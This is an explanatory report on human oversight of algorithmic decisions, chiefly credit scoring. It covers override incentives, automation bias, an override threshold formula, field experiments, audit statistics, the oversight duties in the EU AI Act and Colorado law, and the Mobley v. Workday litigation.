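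A working override control changes the decision itself instead of just recording the operator's disagreement, as a comment box does. Even a working control is of little use if managers don't want operators to use it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers were formally allowed to change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. Some local managers also discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia, staff were supposed to check the debt notices that the Robodebt system produced for welfare recipients. Management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

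Loan officers face a penalty for overriding a model's refusals, though perhaps no manager intended it. If an officer approves someone the model refused and the borrower defaults, the default appears next to her name in the records, but nobody finds out if she leaves a wrongful refusal alone. An officer who never overrides a refusal therefore has no such defaults on her record. To remove this penalty, the lender would have to judge her overrides as a group and accept that a sensible policy produces some defaults.

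The AI Act turns some of these conditions into duties. Under Article 14(4), a developer must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate,

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
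- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For credit scoring, hiring and the other uses listed in Annex III, both articles apply from 2 December 2027, because the EU postponed the sections that contain them.

Neither article sets a minimum time per case or protects an operator whose override turns out badly. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) concludes that the Act only partly equips human overseers to make decisions fairer. It criticises how the Act divides duties between developers and deployers, and the lack of provisions on how an organisation should arrange oversight. The Polish case supports the second criticism. A developer could comply with Article 14(4) by supplying a clear and well-documented override function, and an employer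 could still make operators too afraid to use it.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output even when other information suggests that it is wrong. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experienced radiologists were susceptible too. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount an algorithm's advice when it would be better to follow it. It often begins after people see the algorithm make a mistake.

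An operator's rate of agreement with a system doesn't show how well she tells its correct outputs from its wrong ones. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS thinks this raises questions about how far the officers judged for themselves. It does, but the rate alone can't answer them. Suppose a system makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 95 right, and two operators each accept 95 of them. If one operator rejects the five wrong decisions, every final decision is correct, but if the other rejects five correct ones, ten final decisions are wrong.

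Good systems are also harder to supervise. An operator who rarely sees an error tends to become less watchful, and she may reasonably wonder why she should trust herself over a system her employer bought because it outperforms her. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in a 1983 article on industrial automation, which the EDPS quotes, and concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

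### When an override is justified

An operator needs a standard for deciding when to override the output. For a loan, that standard depends on the chance of repayment and on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let G be the lender's gain if the borrower repays, L the lender's loss if the borrower defaults, and H the harm to a refused applicant who would have repaid.

| | She would repay | She would default |
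|---|---|---|
| Approve | +G | −L |
| Refuse | −H | 0 |

Let p be the officer's estimate of the chance of repayment after everything she has learned about the applicant. Approving is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, and refusing is worth −pH. Approving is therefore better when

pG − (1 − p)L > −pH

which rearranges to

p > L/(L + G + H).

Suppose a bad loan costs the lender four times what a good one earns, so L = 4 and G = 1. If the lender ignores the harm to applicants, H = 0 and the officer should approve anyone whose chance of repaying exceeds 4/5, or 0.8. If a wrongful refusal costs the applicant three times what the lender would have earned, H = 3 and the threshold falls to 4/8, or 0.5.

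Suppose an officer reverses 200 of the 2,400 refusals, and 120 of those borrowers (60 per cent) repay. She clearly has some skill, because only 29 per cent of all refused applicants would have repaid, or about 58 of 200 picked at random. But the lender gains 120 on the good loans and loses 320 on the 80 bad ones, so her overrides fail the first test with a net loss of 200. They pass the second test, because counting the harm she spared the 120 borrowers adds 360 and turns the loss into a gain of 160.

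The tests differ only in whether they count the applicant's loss, so data on repayment cannot show which is right. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, likewise treats the level of risk at which a court should call a defendant dangerous as a question of values.

An individual officer shouldn't make that choice alone, however. If she counts the harm to applicants and her colleague does not, whether someone with a 0.6 chance of repaying gets a loan will depend on which of them reviews the application. A lender that accepts H = 3 should lower its cut-off to 0.5 for everyone. Officers would then override only to correct p, when they have learned something the model did not take into account. For example, if the cut-off is 0.8 and the model puts an applicant at 0.74, a signed contract for a better-paid job might raise the applicant's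 chance to 0.85. The officer can justify that override by the lender's own standard. If she approves the applicant at 0.74 because she finds the cut-off too strict, she is changing the lender's policy for that applicant alone.

A good average can also hide bad overrides. Suppose the officer reversed 100 of the 200 refusals after seeing new documents, and 90 of those borrowers repaid. She reversed the other 100 on a hunch, and 30 repaid, about as many as if she had picked at random. The first hundred overrides pass both tests, but the second hundred fail both, because even with H = 3 their losses exceed their benefits by 160. She should keep reading documents and stop overriding on hunches, but the lender will only notice the difference if it records her reason for each override.

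It also needs enough cases. With 120 successes in 200 cases, her true success rate is probably between 53 and 67 per cent, so the lender can be fairly confident that she fails one test and passes the other. With 12 successes in 20, the range is roughly 36 to 81 per cent, and she might pass or fail either test.

The same formula applies when an officer refuses someone the model would have approved, as some lenders do with applicants who have a court judgment against them. But the lender never learns whether a refusal was right, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the same problem for defendants whom judges detain. Lenders should be more suspicious of overrides that hurt the applicant than of those that help, since an officer can make the same mistake for years without anyone noticing.

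### Do operators catch bad advice?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large experiment on this question, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. These people added up numbers against the clock as a stand-in for job performance. They also received money, which tripled in value, and chose how much to send back, which stood in for repaying a loan.

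The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and paid them according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" system that used both. The generic system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

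The professionals did not follow either kind of advice very often, and they followed both at the same rate. Even when the system gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

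Yet this weak influence changed whom the professionals chose. Those who decided alone favoured women. With the fair system that preference disappeared, and with the generic system it became a preference for men. The fair system did not remove bias by nationality. The participants did not defer to the machine and knew about the risk of discrimination, but their oversight still failed to keep the generic system's bias out of the results.

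The choices involved a few euros and a short list of facts about each applicant, so they may not represent how a loan officer treats a full file. A field experiment in American college admissions is closer to real work. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* tested whether arbitrary differences between equally good models affect experts' decisions, using 19,545 applications to a selective university in the 2022 admissions cycle. The researchers built two models of similar accuracy, which scored applicants from 1 to 10 and gave different scores to 73 per cent of them. They randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see for each application.

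Where the models disagreed, officers admitted about 4.4 per cent of applicants when shown the higher score and 4.0 per cent when shown the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant. The officers apparently treated the score as one item among essays, references and other material, as the university intended.

The result is reassuring but less conclusive than it looks. The margin of error allows for an increase of about 1.1 points, which would improve a typical applicant's chances by around a quarter. The two scores were often only one step apart, and no score automatically admitted or eliminated anyone. A score matters much more at a bank that refuses everyone below a cut-off unless an officer intervenes. The experiment shows that officers were hard to sway, but it does not show whether they chose well.

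### Evidence that human judgment adds something

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) measured whether a risk score improved child-protection workers' decisions. They ran a field experiment in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five people decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random selection of families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. A model calculated the score mostly from the family's past contact with the service and did not use the new allegation, which the team had just heard. The trial covered 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022.

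Grimon and Mills used hospital records to track the children afterwards, combining six kinds of visit that can indicate maltreatment into one index. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower when teams had access to the score. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower, although a difference that large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100 if the score had no effect. Teams with the score investigated more of the children who later proved to be at risk of harm and fewer of the others. They did not investigate more families overall, nor did they simply pick those with high scores.

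The score may also have made the teams fairer. Without access to it, they were far more likely to investigate a Black child with a low risk score than other children with similarly low scores. Access to the score largely closed that gap, but only 170 of the children were Black. Differences in harm between groups also shrank, but not by a statistically significant amount.

The software gave these teams a score but no recommendation, so they were not overriding it in the strict sense. The experiment did not include decisions by the algorithm alone, which would have been unlawful and impractical. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but this estimate comes from modelling and is weaker evidence than the comparison between teams with and without the score.

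*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) looked more directly at what people add to an algorithm. It analysed records from a trial at Georgia State University in which software flagged students at risk and specially trained advisers decided how to help. Five advisers held 5,269 meetings over four years and logged their actions using a list of 20 types of intervention, such as correcting a student's timetable or suggesting career counselling.

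Schechtman and colleagues found that, among students with the same recorded facts, advisers' use of five types of intervention was connected with how the students later fared. These five types made up about two-thirds of everything the advisers did. If the advisers had relied only on facts that an algorithm could also use, there should have been no such connection. Their notes mention money troubles, personal circumstances and career plans that the software did not have.

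Schechtman and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't prove expertise. A connection could mean that the adviser picked the right help for the student, or only that she noticed who was struggling and gave them help that made no difference. The researchers also lacked the software's past risk predictions, so they could not tell when an adviser had departed from one. The programme had significant benefits at only one of the eleven institutions in the trial, Georgia State, so other universities cannot assume that their advisers will do as well.

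### Why discretion helps in some settings and adds bias in others

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish three influences on a human prediction: the recorded facts that the model also uses, relevant facts that nobody recorded, and noise. Noise, such as the person's own tiredness or a defendant's manner in court, may affect her strongly but predicts little. An override improves on the model when the unrecorded facts contribute more than the noise does.

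This explains much of the contrast between the experiments. The child-protection teams had heard the allegation, and the advisers had talked to the students. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw only information about an applicant that the generic system had already used. Their overrides could therefore only replace the system's weighting of those facts with their own, which included a preference for people of their nationality. The studies differ in many other ways, including the stakes and the use of teams, so missing information is probably not the whole explanation.

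Extra information doesn't guarantee a better decision either, because operators may rely on the wrong facts. Judges see and hear much that a risk score leaves out, and they override scores often. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, in which a minority made better decisions than the algorithm about whom to release before trial. Those judges were less likely to release defendants whose files mentioned aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will reoffend or miss a hearing.

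The evidence on race is mixed. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges who departed from a risk tool's sentencing advice tended to be more lenient towards defendants who were young, married or employed, while Black defendants received longer sentences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this may reflect bias against people outside the judge's own group. The pattern does not prove bias, because the judges may have known things about the cases that the researchers did not. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* summarises Albright's study of bail in Kentucky, which found that, among similar defendants, judges overrode the recommended default to impose harsher conditions more often when the defendant was Black.

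In child protection, by contrast, discretion has reduced racial disparity. The same article cites research by Cheng and colleagues on call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap in investigation rates between Black and white children, and the screeners narrowed it to 9 per cent.

The only randomised trial of risk scores in a real court covered 1,891 cases and found neither benefit nor harm. Decisions followed the tool's recommendation about 70 per cent of the time. Access to the score made no significant difference to mistakes about who would reoffend, including when the researchers compared defendants by race and gender. Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluated only one judge, so it can't show how judges in general behave. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign in the wider research that judges rely too much on scores,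 and in Virginia the scores' influence declined over time.

Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, who said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. A loan officer who does this sets H at zero in the override formula because she thinks her bank does. So putting a human in charge doesn't by itself give the applicant anyone on her side. If a lender wants officers to consider the harm of a wrongful refusal, it has to tell them how much weight to give that harm.

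### Ways to improve overrides

Researchers have documented bad overrides more thoroughly than they have tested remedies, and hardly any of the tests took place in lending. Most of the remedies below are reasonable inferences from other kinds of work.

An operator who records her own judgment before seeing the system's output can't simply copy it. The EDPS mentions radiology departments that encourage clinicians to do this. The employer also gets a record of what she would have decided unaided. However, this doesn't correct her own biases, and she may defend her first view against a correct score. It also takes time, because she has to assess every file from the beginning. A lender could use this method for a random tenth of refusals and compare the officer's judgments there with her decisions on the rest. If she often disagrees with the model when she can't see its score and almost never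 when she can, she is probably deferring to it.

Airport security software tests screeners by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and immediately showing them whether they spotted the weapons. A lender could test loan officers the same way by seeding their work with altered old applications. For example, it might add a stranger's debt to the file of a borrower who repaid, so that the score drops below the cut-off, and check whether the officer notices that the debt is missing from the bank statements. About ten such files would identify an officer who approves outputs without reading them, but telling a good officer from an average one would take many more. The method works best for clerical errors because they are easy to plant. It is harder to construct a file in which every entry is right and the model is still wrong.

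**Recorded reasons.** A written reason lets the lender separate overrides based on documents from those based on hunches. But if officers have to write one only when they disagree with the output, agreeing becomes easier. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this kind of extra work on 2,784 online workers, who checked figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. When workers who flagged an error also had to correct it, they flagged fewer errors and accepted more wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Loan officers, as professionals, may be more conscientious, but the remedy takes little effort. The lender can ask for one line of explanation for every decision, whether or not the officer agrees with the system.

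**Second reviewers.** Suppose two reviewers work independently and each would catch 60 per cent of wrongful refusals. If either can reverse a refusal, together they will correct 84 per cent (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), although they will also approve more bad loans. If both have to agree, they will correct only 36 per cent (0.6 × 0.6), which is worse than one reviewer alone. If the second reviewer sees the first one's conclusion and goes along with it, the lender pays for two reviews but gets the same result as from one.

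From 2 December 2027, when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the AI Act will generally require two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. For ordinary loans this would be expensive. A lender might save money by sending only overrides to a second reviewer, but that again makes disagreeing harder than agreeing, so the lender should also send some cases in which the first officer accepted the output. The extra step does not necessarily stop people from intervening. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which child-welfare workers were less likely to follow risk scores that were wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from them.

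Operators can also discuss the score as a group. Grimon and Mills found that the score improved fairness more when larger teams used it. But the county did not assign workers to teams at random, so the larger teams may have differed in other ways.

**Tracking overrides by group.** Neither the officer nor her manager can see a group pattern by looking at individual files. The 120 correct overrides in the lending example could have very different effects depending on whom they help.

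| Wrongful refusals that remain per 100 applicants | Group A | Group B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 5.0 | 15.0 | 3.0 times |
| 100 correct overrides in A, 20 in B | 3.8 | 14.0 | 3.7 times |
| 40 correct overrides in A, 80 in B | 4.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 times |

An officer could produce either result with the same success rate. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend reviewing overrides for bias. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the EU Policy Lab's summary of the same experiment, suggests showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The professionals complained that they never learned how their decisions had turned out.

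The lender should compare repayment rates as well as the number of overrides in each group. If 80 per cent of the group B borrowers whose rejections an officer overrode repay their loans, and only 50 per cent of those in group A do, she may be demanding stronger evidence from people in group B before she overrides a rejection. Many lenders don't record their applicants' ethnicity, however. One officer's overrides may also be too few to compare, so the lender may have to pool those of a whole department.

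This remedy is the most important for a lender to include, because the others can all make officers more careful without making them fairer. It also matters for later applicants, since a developer who retrains a model on biased overrides will build the bias into every later score. If officers keep reversing the same kind of refusal, the fault is probably in the system, and fixing it there is faster than correcting one file at a time.

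## From individual complaints to a finding about the system

When loan officers keep reversing the same kind of refusal, they have good reason to suspect the model, but they don't know how many people it has harmed or what is wrong with it. A developer needs to know both before changing anything. Someone therefore has to turn the separate cases into an oversight finding, a documented conclusion by a reviewer, auditor, regulator or court that a system causes a specified harm.

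### Where a finding can start

One appeal can be enough to reveal a wider fault if the same error can be searched for in other files. Suppose an applicant proves that a debt on her file belongs to someone with the same name. The lender can search all 2,400 refusals for debts that the credit agency matched by name alone, rerun those applications without them, and count how many results change. But this method doesn't work if the fault is that the model underestimates the creditworthiness of self-employed people, because their files contain no wrong entry to search for.

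Override logs can also cover people who never appeal, but they contain only the errors that officers noticed. Besides the officer's reason, each entry should give the model version and what happened to the loan. Montgomery (2026) points out in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* that such records show an approval as a human decision but not whether the reviewer had any practical alternative.

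Journalists can sometimes investigate a system from outside. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica obtained risk scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges over the next two years. Among those who were not charged again, the software had rated about 45 per cent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. The reporters could do this because the records were public, but a journalist investigating a bank's loan decisions would need a leak or many volunteers because the files are private.

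Litigants can ask a court to order a company to hand over its records, but a case takes years and may end in a settlement without any finding. An auditor with access to the files has the advantage of choosing which cases to examine, including those nobody complained about.

### Why complaint counts mislead

In the lending example, 40 people in group A and 15 in group B appeal, so A appears to have the bigger problem. A still looks worse when the lender divides appeals by refusals, which gives 2.5 per cent for A and 1.9 per cent for B. The success rate of appeals is 80 per cent in both groups, so it shows no difference. B looks worse only when the lender divides appeals by all applicants, which gives 0.75 per cent for B and 0.5 per cent for A. Even then, B looks only one and a half times as bad as A, when it is actually three times as bad.

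The counts mislead because wrongly refused people in B appeal half as often as those in A. The lender can't correct for this without knowing how many people it wrongly refused, which is what it was trying to find out. Appeals can also double because the lender made the appeal link in its letters clearer. An auditor can therefore use complaints to decide which problems to look for, but they are a poor measure of how common those problems are.

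### What a usable finding contains

A usable finding describes the harm (wrongful refusals), who bears it, how large it is, its likely cause, and the version of the system that produced it. "The model is biased against group B" gives a developer little of this information. The size should be reported with a range. It also needs a clear denominator, because the disparity in the example is threefold per applicant but only one and a half times per refusal.

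The lender should record which version of the model made each decision, which is easy to forget. Suppose it replaced the model in March, and the gap between the groups was 20 percentage points under the old version and 5 under the new one. An audit that drew equally on decisions from both would report a gap of 12.5 points, which is wrong for either version. The lender should also record the cut-off in use at the time, because moving it can change the number of wrongful refusals even if the model stays the same.

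The explanation of the cause can be tentative. A lender that knows it is wrongly refusing hundreds of people has reason to act before it knows exactly why, for example by sending similar cases to an officer.

### An audit of 200 refusals in each group

Suppose an auditor draws 200 refusals at random from each group and has reviewers examine them again. The reviewers find 50 wrongful refusals in A (25 per cent) and 75 in B (37.5 per cent), a difference of 12.5 percentage points. Another sample would have given a slightly different answer. The usual measure of that variation is the standard error:

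√(0.25 × 0.75/200 + 0.375 × 0.625/200) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 points

A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 9 points, on either side of the result, so here it runs from about 3.5 to 21.5 points. If the auditor repeated the exercise many times, about 95 per cent of such intervals would contain the true difference. This one excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. But the size of the gap is still uncertain, and a 21-point gap would be a much bigger problem than a 4-point one.

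With only 50 refusals from each group and the same rates, the standard error doubles and the interval runs from about −5.5 to 30.5. Because the interval now includes zero, the sample is too small to tell whether the lender treats the groups equally. Given the true rates in the example, an audit of this size would miss the disparity almost three times in four, while one with 200 per group would miss it less than one time in four. A lender could therefore commission a small audit and truthfully announce that it had found no significant difference, so anyone reading such an announcement should ask for the interval.

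To find the harm per applicant, the auditor multiplies each rate by the share of the group that the lender refused. That gives 5 per 100 applicants in group A (20 per cent of 25) and 15 per 100 in group B (40 per cent of 37.5). The estimate for group B is 300 people, with an interval of roughly 245 to 355.

Small groups are harder to assess. If the lender refused only 60 women over 60 in group B, the auditor can examine every case but will still learn little about how the model will treat the next 60. The auditor could pool several months' refusals, as long as the model version and cut-off stayed the same. Comparing many small groups also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, an auditor who makes 20 comparisons can expect about one even if there are no real differences.

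### Nobody sees whether refused applicants would have repaid

Reviewers have only the documents to judge from, so they may misjudge some refusals, which the calculation so far does not allow for. Suppose they recognise 80 per cent of the wrongful refusals but also mistake 10 per cent of the correct ones for wrongful. On average they would then count 27.5 per cent of refusals in A as wrongful (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1) and 36.25 per cent in B. The gap shrinks to 8.75 points, and even with 200 files per group the interval just includes zero.

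Reviewers who are equally likely to misjudge cases from either group therefore understate the disparity. Reviewers who are more generous to one group can create a disparity or hide one. The auditor should remove information about group membership from the files where possible, and have two reviewers judge some of the same cases separately.

The lender could get a firmer answer by lending to the 400 people in the sample and waiting. It would expect 275 of them to default. If a default costs four times what a good loan earns, as in the earlier example of overrides, the lender's net loss would equal the profit on 975 good loans. It could reduce that loss by making the loans smaller or by lending only to applicants near the cut-off, but with the second option it would learn nothing about the other applicants. Checking refused applicants' records with other lenders would be cheaper, but those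 records leave out people who could not borrow anywhere. They also reflect the terms of the other lenders' loans, and someone who defaulted on a loan at 30 per cent interest might have repaid one at 10 per cent.

### Group membership and Article 4a

An auditor can't compare groups if nobody recorded who belongs to them. American rules generally forbid lenders from asking about race when someone applies for an ordinary loan. In the EU, the GDPR puts ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation among its "special categories" of data, which organisations may process only under strict conditions. Age and sex are not on that list, so a European lender can usually compare men with women more easily than one ethnic group with another.

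*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, added an Article 4a to deal with this. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, developers of high-risk systems may exceptionally process special categories of data to the extent "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, with appropriate safeguards. Article 10(5) of the original Act already gave a similar permission, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It also required developers to restrict access to the sensitive data and delete them after correcting the bias.

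The Commission wanted to extend the permission beyond developers of high-risk systems to others, including deployers. That matters for a lender that bought its model, because the lender deals with the applicants and the developer may not. The EU's data protection bodies advised in January 2026 that such processing should remain strictly necessary and its scope should be clearly limited by law, as National Law Review reports. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) criticizes the final amendment for weakening or complicating the safeguards. Both worries are reasonable, since a file that links names to ethnicity is dangerous if it leaks or if someone uses it for another purpose. But without any data on ethnicity, the lender can't find out whether it treats ethnic groups differently.

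Article 4a also only permits a lender to collect the data, without requiring it, and applicants may decline to answer, particularly if they fear the answer will count against them. The lender could instead guess their group from names or postcodes. Suppose 10 per cent of the people it labels A really belong to B, and 30 per cent of those it labels B belong to A. If the mislabelled people are typical of their own groups, the measured rates of wrongful refusal become 26.25 per cent for A and 33.75 per cent for B, and the gap falls from 12.5 points to 7.5. Guessing is better than not checking, but the auditor should report how often the guesses are wrong.

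### Two fair measures can disagree

Even perfect data don't determine which comparison matters. Suppose the lender in the example corrects 133 of the 300 wrongful refusals in B and leaves its other decisions alone. Of the 667 refusals that remain in B, 167 are wrongful, or 25 per cent, the same as in A. But B still has 8.3 wrongful refusals per 100 applicants, compared with 5 in A. If the lender corrects 200 instead, both groups have 5 per 100 applicants, but only 17 per cent of refusals in B are wrongful, compared with 25 per cent in A, so by that measure the lender treats A worse.

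The lender can't satisfy both measures by correcting wrongful refusals alone, because it rightly refuses 15 in 100 applicants in A and 25 in 100 in B. To make the groups equal on both, it would also have to lend to some people in B who will default, or refuse more people in A.

ProPublica's article led to a dispute of this kind. The software's developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for Black and white defendants. Northpointe and ProPublica were measuring different things, and both could be right because the groups had different rates of rearrest. An auditor should therefore choose the main measure before seeing the results, give a reason for it, and report the others too. For wrongful refusals, the rate per applicant is a good candidate for the main measure because it reflects the risk a person takes by applying.

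### When the lender bought the model

A lender that bought its model can show a disparity by itself, because it has the applications and the scores, but it may not be able to find the cause. The developer knows which past loans the model was trained on and whether other customers have reported the same problem. If the lender wants the developer to investigate, it should send the version number, the cut-off, the rates with their intervals and a set of cases with names removed.

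Whether the developer has to help depends partly on the contract. Mondaq's *AI Vendor Liability After Mobley v. Workday* describes an employer who receives a demand letter from a rejected applicant and calls the supplier of its screening tool. The supplier points to a contract that caps the supplier's liability, limits the employer's access to information and may even require the employer to cover claims against the supplier. Before signing, a lender should negotiate for the right to test the model and publish the results, access to old versions, notice of every change, and a deadline for the supplier to respond to reported faults.

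Colorado will require some of this by law from January 2027. Under the Colorado General Assembly's act, a developer must give its customers

- a general statement of the system's intended uses and known harmful uses
- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the developer knows them
- its known limitations and risks
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review
- the information they need for their own notices to consumers.

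If the developer withholds any of the information needed for those notices, it must tell the customer. It must also give notice of changes likely to materially affect the output, and keep version identifiers and changelogs for at least three years. Deployers must also keep records for three years, but version identifiers are optional (the records "may include" them). If a lender leaves them out, the developer could have a complete history of the model while nobody knows which version refused which applicant.

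These duties help an auditor get started, but they don't cover test results for different groups, and the phrase "known limitations" gives a developer little reason to look for new ones. They also apply only if the developer marketed or supplied the system for this kind of decision. A bank that builds a model solely for its own use doesn't count as a developer, although it has a deployer's duties.

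Colorado's division of fault between developer and deployer can leave applicants without full compensation. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) note in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* that the act does not create joint and several liability, under which a claimant can collect the whole sum from either party. If a court awards an applicant $10,000 for discrimination and assigns 70 per cent of the fault to a bankrupt lender and 30 per cent to the developer, she can collect only the developer's share of $3,000.

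### The AI Act's duties to investigate and correct

The AI Act requires developers to act on what they learn about their systems. Under Article 26, deployers must monitor high-risk systems. If a deployer has reason to think that using a system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the developer and the authorities and stop using the system. Under Article 20, a developer that has reason to think its system doesn't comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform deployers. If the developer learns that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must immediately investigate the causes, together with the deployer who reported the risk, and inform the authorities.

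The second situation is more useful to the lender in the example. A disparity between groups doesn't by itself breach the Act. A developer could also answer that it had examined its training data for bias, as the Act requires, and that the lender chose the cut-off. But the developer would find it harder to deny that a threefold difference in wrongful refusals is a risk to fundamental rights.

Article 73 requires developers to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as those against discrimination. The developer must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is shorter for deaths (10 days) and for widespread breaches or serious disruption of critical infrastructure (2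 days). The developer must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes, which should stop it from quietly replacing a faulty version.

One mistaken refusal is hardly a serious incident. A pattern of discriminatory refusals could be, but the lender and developer may disagree about when they became "aware" of it. The 55 appeals would probably not be enough to establish awareness, but an audit whose interval excludes zero would be much harder to ignore.

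Articles 20 and 26 apply to credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, the date that Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) gives for the main high-risk duties. They apply to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I from 2 August 2028. The start date of Article 73 is uncertain for the same reason as that of Article 86, the right to an explanation, and a developer could argue that it has nothing to report until December 2027. Preparing now would be sensible, since an investigation will need records from before that date.

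### Mobley v. Workday

The case against Workday shows how hard it is to turn one person's rejections into a finding about a supplier's system. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour.

In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers who use its software. Federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and the plaintiff, Mobley, alleged that employers had delegated to Workday the job of rejecting or advancing applicants. Lin held that it made no difference that software did this work. She gave the example of a supplier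 that sells employers a tool knowing, but not telling them, that it rejects every applicant from historically Black colleges. If suppliers could not be agents, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination, because the employers would not know about it and the supplier would not be the employer.

The reasoning is persuasive, but the ruling has limits. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, and Workday denies them. The ruling also distinguishes software that takes part in the decision from software that only applies an employer's criteria "in a rote way". And because it interprets employment law, someone refused a loan can't simply use it against the company that supplied the bank's model.

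Since then the judge has mostly ruled for the applicants on who can sue and who can be sued. In March 2026 she held that the federal law on age discrimination covers job applicants as well as employees, according to HR Dive. In June she allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to proceed. Under that law, Workday can be liable for its own conduct whether or not its customers are liable, and the law can cover what Workday does from its Californian headquarters even if the applicant lives elsewhere (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). The applicants also argued that Workday was liable as a direct employer because it used the same tools on people applying to work there, but she struck out that theory because they had added it without her permission. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately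 on the age claims (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

The applicants have had less success getting evidence. A magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that Workday could keep its bias-testing data secret, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, advise companies to organise their tests in the same way. This is good advice from a company lawyer's point of view, but it means that the people affected by a disparity may never see the best evidence of it.

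The judge also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Some of those customers had told the applicants to get the data from Workday, and she encouraged the two sides to sort this out. The ruling did give the applicants documents about Workday's own workforce, which may show whether Workday knew of disparities when it used the tools itself.

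The parties now dispute whether one finding could cover everyone. In September, the applicants asked to sue on behalf of a class of people across many employers. They argue that Workday gave its customers the same screening design, so a court can decide once whether it disadvantages a group, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Workday opposed the request on 10 November. It also asked the judge to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. If she agrees, its members could still bring individual cases, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

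Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out Workday's reasons. Two companies built the three disputed features using different data, and each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI features assessed most of the 15,000, and that the applicants' expert could not analyse age because the data don't include it.

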